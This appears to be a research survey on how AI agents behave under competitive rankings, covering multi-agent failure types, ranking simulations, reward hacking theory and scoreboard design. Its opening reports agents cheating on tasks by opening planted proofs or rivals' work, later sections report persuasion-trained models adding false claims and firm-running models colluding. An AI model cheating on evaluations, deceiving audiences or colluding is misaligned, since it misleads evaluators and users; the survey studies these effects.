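An agent's behavior on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but opened a competitor's work every time in the client tasks. Even Claude Opus 5.5, by far the most honest overall, usually opened a planted proof when its task was to prove an open conjecture independently. These tasks were difficult and deliberately included a chance to cheat, so the results don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A low rate of cheating also doesn't prove that an agent is honest, since it might cheat when given a different opportunity.

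Some of the cheating probably reflects uncertainty about what the user allows. Looking up a published proof is fine in many jobs, and Phan and colleagues conveyed the expectation of independent work mostly through context, such as a job interview. When they added a sentence telling agents to do their own work or not to cheat, cheating often fell substantially but did not disappear, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. In a chess task, agents cheated far less when told to show their ability against other players than when told to beat the best chess programs.

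Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case, however, since Claude Opus 5 stated the rule just before breaking it. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less either. Older models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the same opportunity, so skill at finding shortcuts doesn't fully explain why newer agents cheat more.

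## What happens when every competitor optimises the same ranking

A ranking has only one first place, so competitors who all pursue it can't all gain. If every team in a business simulation raises its sales by 10 percent, their market shares don't change. But the teams have spent money, and may have changed their prices, products or advertising, to get those sales. The teams and their customers can therefore end up worse or better off even when the ranking stays the same.

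### Five ways competitors can spoil one another's results

Manheim sorts failures between agents into five types.

*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not expect. In the earlier example, three firms each pushed the market by 4 and together passed its limit of 10. Agents can also steer a system by reacting to one another. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one seller always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the rival always charges 0.99 times the first seller's price. Either rule is harmless against a fixed price, but together they raise the price by 28.7 percent a round, and a $50 book passes $10 million after 49 rounds.

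In a *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for a fixed resource and divide it in proportion to their bids. Suppose four firms bid for customers worth 1,000 in total profit by spending on advertising. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm spends 187.5, wins a quarter of the customers (worth 250) and keeps 62.5. If each had spent only 10, their shares would have been the same and each would have kept 240.

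Neither of these failures requires anyone to intend harm, and neither did the losses that some agents caused their rivals in CEO Arena. In the other three failures, an opponent exploits the victim.

In *adversarial misalignment*, the opponent exploits how the victim makes decisions. A chess program can learn which openings its rival plays worst. If a firm's rival copies its prices, the firm could cut the price of a product that it hardly sells but that earns the rival most of its profit.

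*Input spoofing* means giving the victim false information. A firm could place orders with a rival and later cancel them, so that the rival builds capacity for customers who don't exist. Manheim describes traders who mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel, and sellers who post false reviews. Hiding true information can work just as well, for example when a seller discourages dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews.

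*Goal co-option* occurs when an opponent controls a system that an agent runs on or relies on. If the opponent could edit the file where the agent stores its objective, it could replace "valuation" with "market share". The agent would then pursue the wrong measure just as competently.

### Documents that adapt to a fixed ranker

Websites increasingly compete for places in the answers that language models write. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many documents keep adapting to the same ranking. Each round has three steps:

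1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents that compete for each query. It does this five times with the documents in different orders, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10 percent of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations. It picks the five features most strongly associated with being in or out of the top group.
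3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29 percent of the remaining documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions are to keep all factual claims and invent nothing.

The ranker stays the same for all 20 rounds. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues ran the simulation five times in each of six subject areas, with 20 queries per area and five to ten documents per query.

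The main measure, called quality–ranking alignment, is the correlation between a document's quality score and its closeness to the winners' profile. A value of 1 would mean the closest documents were always the best, and 0 would mean no relation. A second measure is how similar the documents for a query are to one another, with higher values meaning less diversity.

| Subject area | Alignment, start to end | Quality, start to end | Similarity, start to end |
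|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

Alignment fell in every area, while quality and diversity barely changed. A ranking signal can lose its value without any document getting worse. Suppose four out of five good pages have clear headings but only one out of five weak pages does. If there are as many good pages as weak ones, a page with headings is good 80 percent of the time. Once every page has headings, that figure drops to 50 percent, even if quality hasn't changed. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law across a whole population of pages.

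The decline was not steady. In News, alignment was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown an improvement. Alignment was also weak from the start. Because it measures closeness to a profile instead of rank, it doesn't directly show that better documents ended up lower in the ranking.

To check whether rewriting alone could explain the decline, Gao and colleagues ran a version of the simulation with randomly chosen targets in three areas. Alignment fell by 0.036 in News, compared with 0.104 in the main simulation, and hardly changed in Retail. It rose slightly in Debate, but that comparison is weak because alignment started at only 0.009 and could barely fall. On balance, the control suggests that chasing the ranking reduced alignment more than rewriting in general did.

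Real publishers who want to be cited may behave worse than these simulated ones, because they need not follow a rule against inventing facts. Gao and colleagues used another model to check 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented facts in only 3.4 percent.

### Publishers that copy the winner

Competitors converge much more when they can see and copy the winning text. In *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), language models acted as publishers competing for the top place in search results. In each game, four or five publishers revised their documents for one query over 30 rounds. They didn't know how the ranking worked, but they could see earlier documents and their rankings. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same experiments.

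The publishers' documents grew more alike over the rounds. As the game went on, a new winner's document also tended to resemble the previous winner's more closely. With Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the five documents were distinct by the end. Like the firms that copy whichever competitor earned the most, these publishers had a good reason to imitate, since past winners were their only clue to what would rank highly.

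Mordo and colleagues compared four-player games between Llama models with an earlier seven-round contest between students. The students also copied, but less. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the students' four documents were distinct, compared with 3.6 or 3.75 for the models, depending on the prompt. The best student in a game won about 65 percent of the rounds, while the best model won about 35 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. The models in each game were copies of a single model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, so some of their similarity comes from the design. A contest between different models might produce more variety.

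More information about rivals led to more imitation, as it did in the experiments where people saw their competitors' profits. Models given the full rankings from the last two rounds copied more than models given only selected pairs of documents. The ranking method made little difference to how much they copied. An organiser who wants variety may therefore achieve more by changing what competitors see than by changing how they are ranked.

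Copying had some benefits for readers. Human judges rated the models' winning documents as less spammy than the students', though slightly less relevant. In the five-player games, quality tended to fall slightly over the rounds. But when Mordo and colleagues told the models not to copy, the documents became more varied and scored lower on quality and relevance in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues suggest that copying spreads whatever makes the winning document relevant. A rule against copying could therefore protect variety but make the average document worse.

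Documents in CHASE converged far less, probably because the rewriter had to preserve each document's facts and targeted only five general features. Two shops can both add headings and still describe different products. The two studies also measure similarity differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### Winning customers with false claims

Competitors can also win an audience with false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

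Each trained model then competed against the same model without the training, using new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the second version of the training.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
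| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the figure in the news article was at least 78. Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

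Some of these increases are much smaller than the paper's headline percentages suggest. The 14 percent rise in false sales claims that El and Zou report for Llama amounts to about three extra products out of 1,024. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the 6.3-point gain comes from a different version of the training, which raised false claims by only 5.7 percent. The increase for Qwen on social media is large, however, since false claims nearly tripled.

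The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic details, such as age and income, instead of full biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four trained models. So the training does not reliably make models less truthful.

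A real audience might punish some of these claims. The simulated customers saw only the two messages and couldn't check them. A buyer who receives a case in the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou tested the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show how people respond once they discover a false claim.

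El and Zou describe their results as a possible race to the bottom. If all sellers trained this way, their advantages should largely cancel out. When El and Zou matched the two trained versions of the Llama seller against each other, the second version won only 50.5 percent of the comparisons. Two equally trained Llama sellers would each win about half the time, as they did before training, but customers would see more false claims. No seller could safely return to its untrained version alone, because it would lose about 56 percent of the comparisons. This reasoning assumes that the added falsehoods help make the pitches persuasive, which the experiment doesn't establish.

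If the gain doesn't depend on the falsehoods, sellers could keep it and drop them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also finds that training for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour, but it reports that suitable safeguards reduce the risk, which gives some hope that this is possible.

### Developers who compete and stay different

A shared ranking doesn't always make competitors alike. Raman and colleagues, whose model of AI developers appeared earlier in connection with rivals' capabilities, ask when developers who compete on the same leaderboard end up with the same strengths. Developer i chooses how much to invest in each skill and tries to maximise

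u_i = average over rivals j of [Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)] − c(total investment)

Here θ_ik is developer i's capability at skill k, and w_k is the weight of that skill in the overall ranking. σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and c is the cost of the investment. Each developer also has a *production function*, which determines how much capability it gets from a given investment.

If all developers have the same production function, and returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same capabilities. If that equilibrium is stable, small differences between developers lead to only small differences in the result. In one of the paper's examples, even two developers that invest in entirely different inputs end up with almost identical balances of skills.

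*Comparative advantage*, where each developer is relatively better at improving a different skill, can lead developers to invest in different skills. Suppose a ranking gives equal weight to coding and writing. Developer A's capability is ln(1 + x) in coding and a quarter of that in writing, where x is the amount invested in the skill. Developer B has the opposite strengths, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, A invests one unit in coding and nothing in writing, while B does the reverse. Investing slightly more in coding would raise A's average chance of winning by exactly what it costs, while investing the same amount in writing would raise it by only half as much.

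A wins two thirds of the coding comparisons and one third of the writing comparisons, which makes 50 percent overall. It would have won the same share if neither developer had invested anything, but users now have one model that is better at coding and another that is better at writing.

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with LM Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. After removing differences in overall strength, they found no sign that all developers were converging on one profile. Shuffling the scores at random left the similarity between developers almost unchanged. Some developers did resemble one another. For example, Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. Specialisation grew at first and then declined, so the differences may not last.

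Overall performance converged between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For each extra 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next leading model typically gained an extra 4.8 points in that category.

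Use of the models also spread across more developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, which gives little weight to developers with small shares, grew 2.7-fold. Models close to the leader received most of the traffic, but users did not all move to whichever model ranked first.

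This is encouraging evidence against the idea that a public leaderboard must produce identical products. But as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the leaderboard caused either the convergence or the variety. The scores come from the leaderboard itself, so a developer that rose by testing many private variants would also seem to be catching up. And the model rewards a developer's average chance of winning instead of its rank. If a tiny lead were enough to win nearly every comparison, there might be no stable outcome, because the developer behind would always want to leap ahead.

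### Market share and accuracy drift apart

Market share can become a poor guide to quality even when no competitor games the ranking. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* keeps the AI systems fixed and lets only the users' preferences change. It first scores seven systems on 500 factual questions, then simulates ten users who choose between the systems, favour those that have given them correct answers, and occasionally try another.

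Six systems competed for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joined for the next 100. In one version the seventh was Qwen3, the most accurate system, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, which had an average score. The table compares each system's share of users during the second 100 steps with the share it would have if users divided in proportion to accuracy.

| System | Accuracy score | Proportional share | Share when Qwen3 joined late | Share when DeepSeek joined late |
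|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Qwen3 had the same accuracy and faced the same rivals in both columns, but its share was much higher when it was there from the start. Users who already had a good experience with Kimi were slower to switch. Part of the difference may be temporary, because the lower figure includes the period when users were still discovering Qwen3. Llama and DeepSeek were almost equally accurate, yet DeepSeek had more than twice Llama's share in both columns. With only ten users, a few lucky early answers could produce this gap.

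The researchers call the proportional figures "fair" shares, but a user who knew the accuracy scores and cared only about accuracy would always choose Qwen3. Weighting each system's score by its share gives an average of about 38 under proportional shares, 42 when Qwen3 joined late and 48 when it was there from the start. The most concentrated market therefore served its users best, at least while the systems stayed the same. Over a longer period, the developer of a dominant system might have less reason to improve it.

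### When a shared ranking does harm

In the model of Raman and colleagues, the developers' chances of winning always average 50 percent, however much they invest, just as market shares always add up to 100 percent. Competitors as a group can't gain anything in such a ranking, so the effort leaves them worse off overall unless it also brings in new customers or makes their products cheaper to produce. The advertising example, where each firm kept 62.5 instead of 240, assumed a fixed pool of customers. If the campaigns had attracted people who would otherwise have bought nothing, the firms might have recovered the money.

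Customers can gain from a contest that hurts every competitor. When both firms in the earlier pricing example cut their price from 40 to 20, each firm's profit falls from 1,800 to 800, but customers pay half as much per unit and buy more. If the firms had pursued market share with misleading advertisements instead, firms and customers could both have lost. The harm to customers depends on whether the easiest way to climb the ranking also gives them something they want.

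That is more likely when whoever decides the ranking can check what competitors offer. A user who already knows the answer to a factual question can reward accuracy, while El and Zou's simulated customers could reward only a convincing pitch. It is also more likely when the features that raise a competitor's rank are hard to add without improving the product. A site can add headings to a weak page without improving its content, but if coding comparisons reward programs that work, a model has to write working programs to win them.

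Variety depends on the competitors as well as the ranking. Developers with different strengths can compete on the same leaderboard and still build different models, but publishers who can copy the winning document have little reason to write their own. Teams in a business simulation are more like the publishers, because they usually start with identical firms and can often see one another's prices.

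## How competitors and organisers can handle an imperfect scoreboard

A competitor that sees only a market-share ranking has to judge how much it reveals about what the organiser wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study a similar problem for robots whose designers give them an incomplete goal. They propose that a robot treat its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a full definition of it.

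### Reading a stated goal as evidence

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, so she never thinks to add a penalty for lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may later drive through lava. But a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so her choice of reward isn't evidence of how she feels about lava. A robot designed to account for this has a reason to avoid lava.

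Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in their own tests:

P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true score in the tests)

The true score is how well the resulting behaviour serves the designer's real goal, and β is how reliably the designer picks a good reward. At β = 0, the stated reward carries no information about that goal. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible goal is.

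A competitor can reason in the same way about a scoreboard. Suppose an organiser is equally likely to care about market share or valuation, and displays one of them. If the firms in the trial rounds all charged the same price and differed only in product quality, the same firm would have led on both measures and either display would have looked right. A competitor who sees a share ranking should then still put the chance that share decides the contest at 50 percent. Suppose instead that the trials included price wars, which can put different firms ahead on the two measures, and that after watching them the organiser would choose the right display nine times in ten. Seeing a share ranking would then raise that chance to 90 percent.

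This reasoning is weaker for scoreboards than for rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who tries to state the right goal but makes random mistakes, whereas an organiser may display share only because it is easy to calculate, or to keep the real criterion secret. The method also fails if neither the true goal nor something close to it is among the possibilities the agent considers. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible goals, provided the agent can assign starting probabilities to them and approximately update them. A team could therefore include final cash in its list, but only if it thought of that possibility.

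### A price that wins on either measure

Once the robot has a set of plausible goals, it can choose the route with the highest worst-case score across them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with two sensors that agreed during training but not afterwards. They compare the sensors to winning and scoring points in a racing game, which go together until someone finds a loophole. Their robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised. It entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward function literally, although every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava.

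In the two-firm pricing example, firm A can hedge in this way if its rival B charges 40. A then wins on both share and value at any price between 25 and 40, such as 30, but only on share at 20. Its lead in value is largest at 32.5.

Whether such a price exists depends on B. A outsells B whenever it charges less, but it is then worth more than B only if the two prices add up to more than 65. Both conditions can hold only if B charges more than 32.5. If B charges 30, A has to choose:

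| A's price | A's share | A's value | B's value | A wins on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 52.1% | 13,320 | 13,600 | Share |
| 30 | 50.0% | 14,000 | 14,000 | Neither |
| 32 | 47.8% | 14,520 | 14,400 | Valuation |

Asking the organiser is most useful in this situation. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that valuation decides, its best choice without an answer is to charge 32, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. A reliable answer would raise that to 100 percent. Against a rival that stays at 40, the answer would not improve A's chance of winning, but it could still matter to an owner who cares only about A's own value and would therefore prefer to charge 40.

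B may not keep its price at 40. If it charges 37.5, its most profitable reply to A's price of 30, A still leads on both measures, but its lead in value shrinks from 1,000 to 375. If B matches the price of 30, the firms tie and A no longer has a hedge.

Planning for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose A charges 40 and doesn't know whether the organiser will reward its share or its own value regardless of how B does. Any lower price would reduce A's value and any higher price would reduce its share, so a worst-case planner keeps the price at 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also found that the robot's plan depends on the reference point used to compare goals. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to dealing with misstated goals.

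A team should ask before the first round which measure decides the contest, on what date, and by what formula. Asking is legitimate, whereas CheatBench counted opening a withheld rubric as cheating. An organiser who tells one team will probably have to tell the others too, but a team that would have guessed wrong still benefits.

### Why a strong reward on one task can backfire

An organiser who rewards what is easy to measure may get less of everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

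Suppose a manager on a fixed salary will happily work ten hours and divide them between selling and improving the product however the owner asks. The owner can measure the selling but not the product work. The firm's gain is the hours of selling multiplied by the hours of product work, so an even split produces 5 × 5 = 25. If the owner adds a bonus for selling, each hour moved from the product to selling earns the manager more money for the same effort, so the manager spends all the time selling. Even if the bonus leads the manager to work two extra hours, the gain is 12 × 0 = 0.

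For a case like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that among contracts that pay a salary plus a fixed rate for measured results, the best has a rate of zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The rate drops all the way to zero because the unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds both tasks equally tiring. If selling made work on the product easier, for example by bringing in useful complaints, a sales bonus could encourage both.

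Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the idea to AI agents that respond partly to their evaluation and partly to what the designer really wants. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort, and its result on each of two tasks is the square root of the effort it spends there. The designer values both results equally but evaluates only sales. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the designer's aim, it divides its effort like this:

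| Evaluation's weight on sales | Effort on sales | Effort on product | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.83 |

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent always puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, and they conclude that reward hacking is not a correctable bug. The size of the loss also matters, and in this example it is 5 percent with a moderate reward and 14 percent with a strong one. They compare the agent with an ideal one that already shares the designer's aim and uses all its effort. An imperfect reward may still be better than none if the agent would do little work without one.

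Owners can also divide the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A firm run by several AI agents could reward one agent for sales and assign product development to another with no sales target. The split would help less if the sales agent could spend the development budget on discounts.

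A third solution is to make competitors bear the long-term consequences of their decisions. In fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned stores usually had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to ownership, since a franchisee who damages the store's future also loses from it. Judging a business simulation by company valuation has a similar effect if the formula takes the future into account.

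### What to show competitors

The simplest remedy for a misleading scoreboard is to display the winning criterion. In a business simulation, the organiser already has the formula, and a firm that charges 20 to lead on share would see at once that it was second on valuation. But a valuation halfway through the game is only a proxy for the final one. In CEO Arena, money spent on a factory reduces a firm's score immediately, while the extra sales come weeks later, so an agent that watched its score too closely might never expand. If the deciding score comes from withheld data, showing it also lets competitors adapt to those data, unless the organiser limits what each score reveals, as the Ladder does.

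Displaying several measures makes a conflict between them visible, but competitors still need to know which one decides the winner. Players of Back Bay Battery can see revenue, profit and growth but have no guidance on how to weigh them, so a team can concentrate on whichever ranking it happens to lead.

An organiser can show each firm only its own score, without ranks. Firms then have fewer chances to copy the leader or harm a rival to improve their own rank. But a firm worth 14,000 can't tell whether it is doing well, and it may keep a mediocre strategy because it never learns that a better one exists.

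Delaying the standings also limits copying and late gambles, since competitors have less time to react to them. Delay suits a long contest better than a six-round simulation, where waiting three rounds for feedback leaves only three to use it. *Designing Dynamic Contests* suggests a middle course of using intermediate awards to control when contestants learn about the state of the competition. For example, an award for the first firm to reach a certain valuation reveals that someone has reached it without publishing every firm's position each week.

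Theory doesn't settle whether competitors work harder when they can see the standings. Those far behind may give up, while others may keep working to stay in contention. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2018) estimated a model from 55 Kaggle contests and simulated changes to the prizes, to who could take part and to the information competitors received. Outcomes were most sensitive to the information, so the choice of whether to show the standings is still important.

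Some organisers conceal the criterion to stop competitors from gaming it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer does not. If the worker knows how the employer will reward each task, they put too much effort into the easier one. A risk-averse worker who is unsure which task will earn more has a reason to do some of both.

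Suppose the worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the employer will toss a coin afterwards to decide which one to pay for. An even split guarantees pay for five hours. A worker who finds one task easier might spend seven hours on it and three on the other, and will then be paid for either seven hours or three. The scheme's drawback is that a risk-averse worker wants compensation for this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the opaque scheme is still better than the transparent one.

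Keeping the winning criterion secret is less suited to a contest with one prize. A firm that cares only about finishing first may put everything into one measure, because if it guesses right, it beats the firms that hedged. Secrecy also gives firms a reason to look for the hidden criterion, and it penalises honest competitors who guess wrong.

### What happened when organisers changed the rules

Organisers can also change how they score competitors, for example by using lotteries that reward honest forecasts or judges that comment on the quality of each answer. *House Rules*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested several such changes on language-model agents. The agents played in a poker tournament, bought and sold code in a marketplace, and talked in a public chat. The main data come from 39 runs.

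When the agents' scores depended on their finishing positions, some showed extreme "laddering", a poker term for avoiding risky hands and waiting for other players to go out. This improves a player's position without winning many chips. Extreme laddering occurred in 19 of 291 cases, counting each agent in each run as one case. That is about 25 times the rate expected by chance, since shuffling the outcomes within each game would produce fewer than one such case on average.

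Rewarding rank can therefore produce caution as well as the gambling that a single prize encourages. If fourth place scores more than fifth, a player with few chips may do better to wait for someone else to be eliminated. Organisers who want bold play should use different scoring rules from those who want steady play, even though both sets of rules reward rank.

The marketplace rules had large effects too. All three versions below used the same cooperative prompt:

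| Marketplace rules | Purchases in three hours |
|---|---|
| Public reviews, buyer pays seller | 12.2 |
| No public reviews, buyer pays seller | 2.5 |
| Public reviews, purchase costs buyer nothing | 32.0 |

Reviews presumably helped because buyers cannot easily judge code before using it. But the number of purchases is itself a proxy. Agents that pay nothing have little reason to refuse code they don't need, so 32 free purchases may be worth less to them than 12 paid ones.

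The information agents had about one another also affected their behaviour, though the evidence is slight. When the display showed each agent's model family, one agent asked others in its family to coordinate with it, but none answered.

Telling agents how to behave may achieve less than changing the rules they play under. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied language models that ran firms in Cournot markets, with 90 runs for each set of rules. When an outside system monitored the agents and enforced the rules, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. A prohibition in the prompt brought no reliable improvement. In CheatBench, however, a sentence about honesty in the prompt often reduced cheating. Still, an organiser who displays a share ranking and adds "only valuation counts" can't assume that the sentence cancels out the ranking.

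Agents may also respond to a scoring rule differently than theory predicts. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that language models are sensitive to the wording of their prompts, so a rule designed for perfectly rational players may not change their behaviour. Organisers therefore need to test a new rule on the kind of agents that will take part.

### What ranking does to people at work

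Barankay's *Rank Incentives* (2012) tested rank displays more directly on people, in a three-year randomised trial with furniture salespeople who earned commission on their own sales and nothing extra for their rank. All of them had previously received their rankings. When Barankay stopped telling some of them, their sales rose by 11 percent. The salespeople handled several brands, and those who ranked worse than they expected shifted their effort to other brands. This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, except that a disappointing rank, rather than a bonus, moved effort from one task to another.

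The effect of a rank also depends on who else can see it. Ashraf (2021) gave workers at a sweater factory their performance ranks either privately or publicly. Private ranks had no effect on productivity on average, while public ranks lowered it. Workers who had been outperforming their friends slowed down only when their co-workers could see the ranks, seemingly because they cared more about fitting in than about finishing first.

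Ranking can also improve performance, as it did for university students and full-time employees in an experiment reported in *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees*. The improvement was greater among people less averse to risk. Tasks in such experiments are usually short and give participants little else to put their effort into, whereas Barankay's salespeople could switch brands and Ashraf's workers had friends to consider. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but the studies differ in many other ways.

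The findings don't transfer easily to language-model agents. An agent has no colleagues to resent its success, and a simulation may give every agent the same amount of time and computation whatever its rank. A ranking is therefore more likely to change what an agent works on than how hard it works, so the switching between brands is the most relevant result.

### An experiment to isolate the display

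To learn whether a share ranking lowers valuations, an experimenter would have to change only the ranking. Every agent would get the same instructions, which say that only its firm's final valuation counts. The experimenter would randomly assign each market to one of four displays: a share rank, a valuation rank, both, or neither. Each set of four markets would use the same agents, starting positions and random seed.

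*Artificial Institutions* (2026) has a similar design. It gives language models the same instructions and fixed values, then changes the trading rules. Its four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and its four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain is therefore always 120, from three trades, and any difference in results between markets must come from the rules or from chance.

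Showing an agent its rank both gives it new information and draws its attention to a measure. To separate these effects, the experimenter could let all agents look up every firm's sales and valuation in a table, and vary only which rank, if any, appears in each briefing. Agents shown no rank could receive an irrelevant line of the same length. If the share rank still changed behaviour, new information would be an unlikely explanation.

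The experiment also needs two versions, because rivals react. In the first, only one of the eight agents sees the ranking, which measures how the display affects that agent's decisions. In the second, all eight see it. A share ranking might do little harm when one agent sees it but start a price war when everyone does.

Final valuation is the main outcome. Suppose firms are worth $100,000 on average with no ranking, $80,000 with a share ranking, $105,000 with a valuation ranking and $100,000 with both. The share ranking would lower the average valuation by $20,000 when shown alone, but by only $5,000 when added to the valuation ranking. An organiser could therefore keep the share ranking as long as the valuation ranking appeared next to it.

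Other outcomes would help explain the effect. If showing agents a share rank raises sales and lowers valuation, it has probably distracted them. If it raises both, it may have alerted them to customers they were neglecting. Prices, marketing budgets and new capacity would show how the agents gained sales. Rivals' valuations would show which of them lost value as a result, and the spread of final valuations would show whether trailing agents gambled. The experimenter should also compare agents by the rank they saw, since firms in first and last place may react in opposite ways.

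Such an experiment could require a lot of computation. If the difference between two matched markets has a standard deviation of $50,000, an experimenter needs about 49 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $20,000. With four displays, the experiment needs 196 markets. Yan and colleagues recorded 8.25 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in 53 runs of CEO Arena. At that rate, 196 markets would use about 31 billion tokens.

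The two-firm pricing game would take far fewer resources to run as a pilot. With the rival's price fixed at 40, an agent that cares only about its own valuation should also charge 40. A price near 32.5 would suggest that the agent is trying to widen its lead in value, and a price below 25 would suggest that it is putting share first. If agents with the same instructions charge 40 without a ranking and 24 when they see a share ranking, the display has changed what they pursue.
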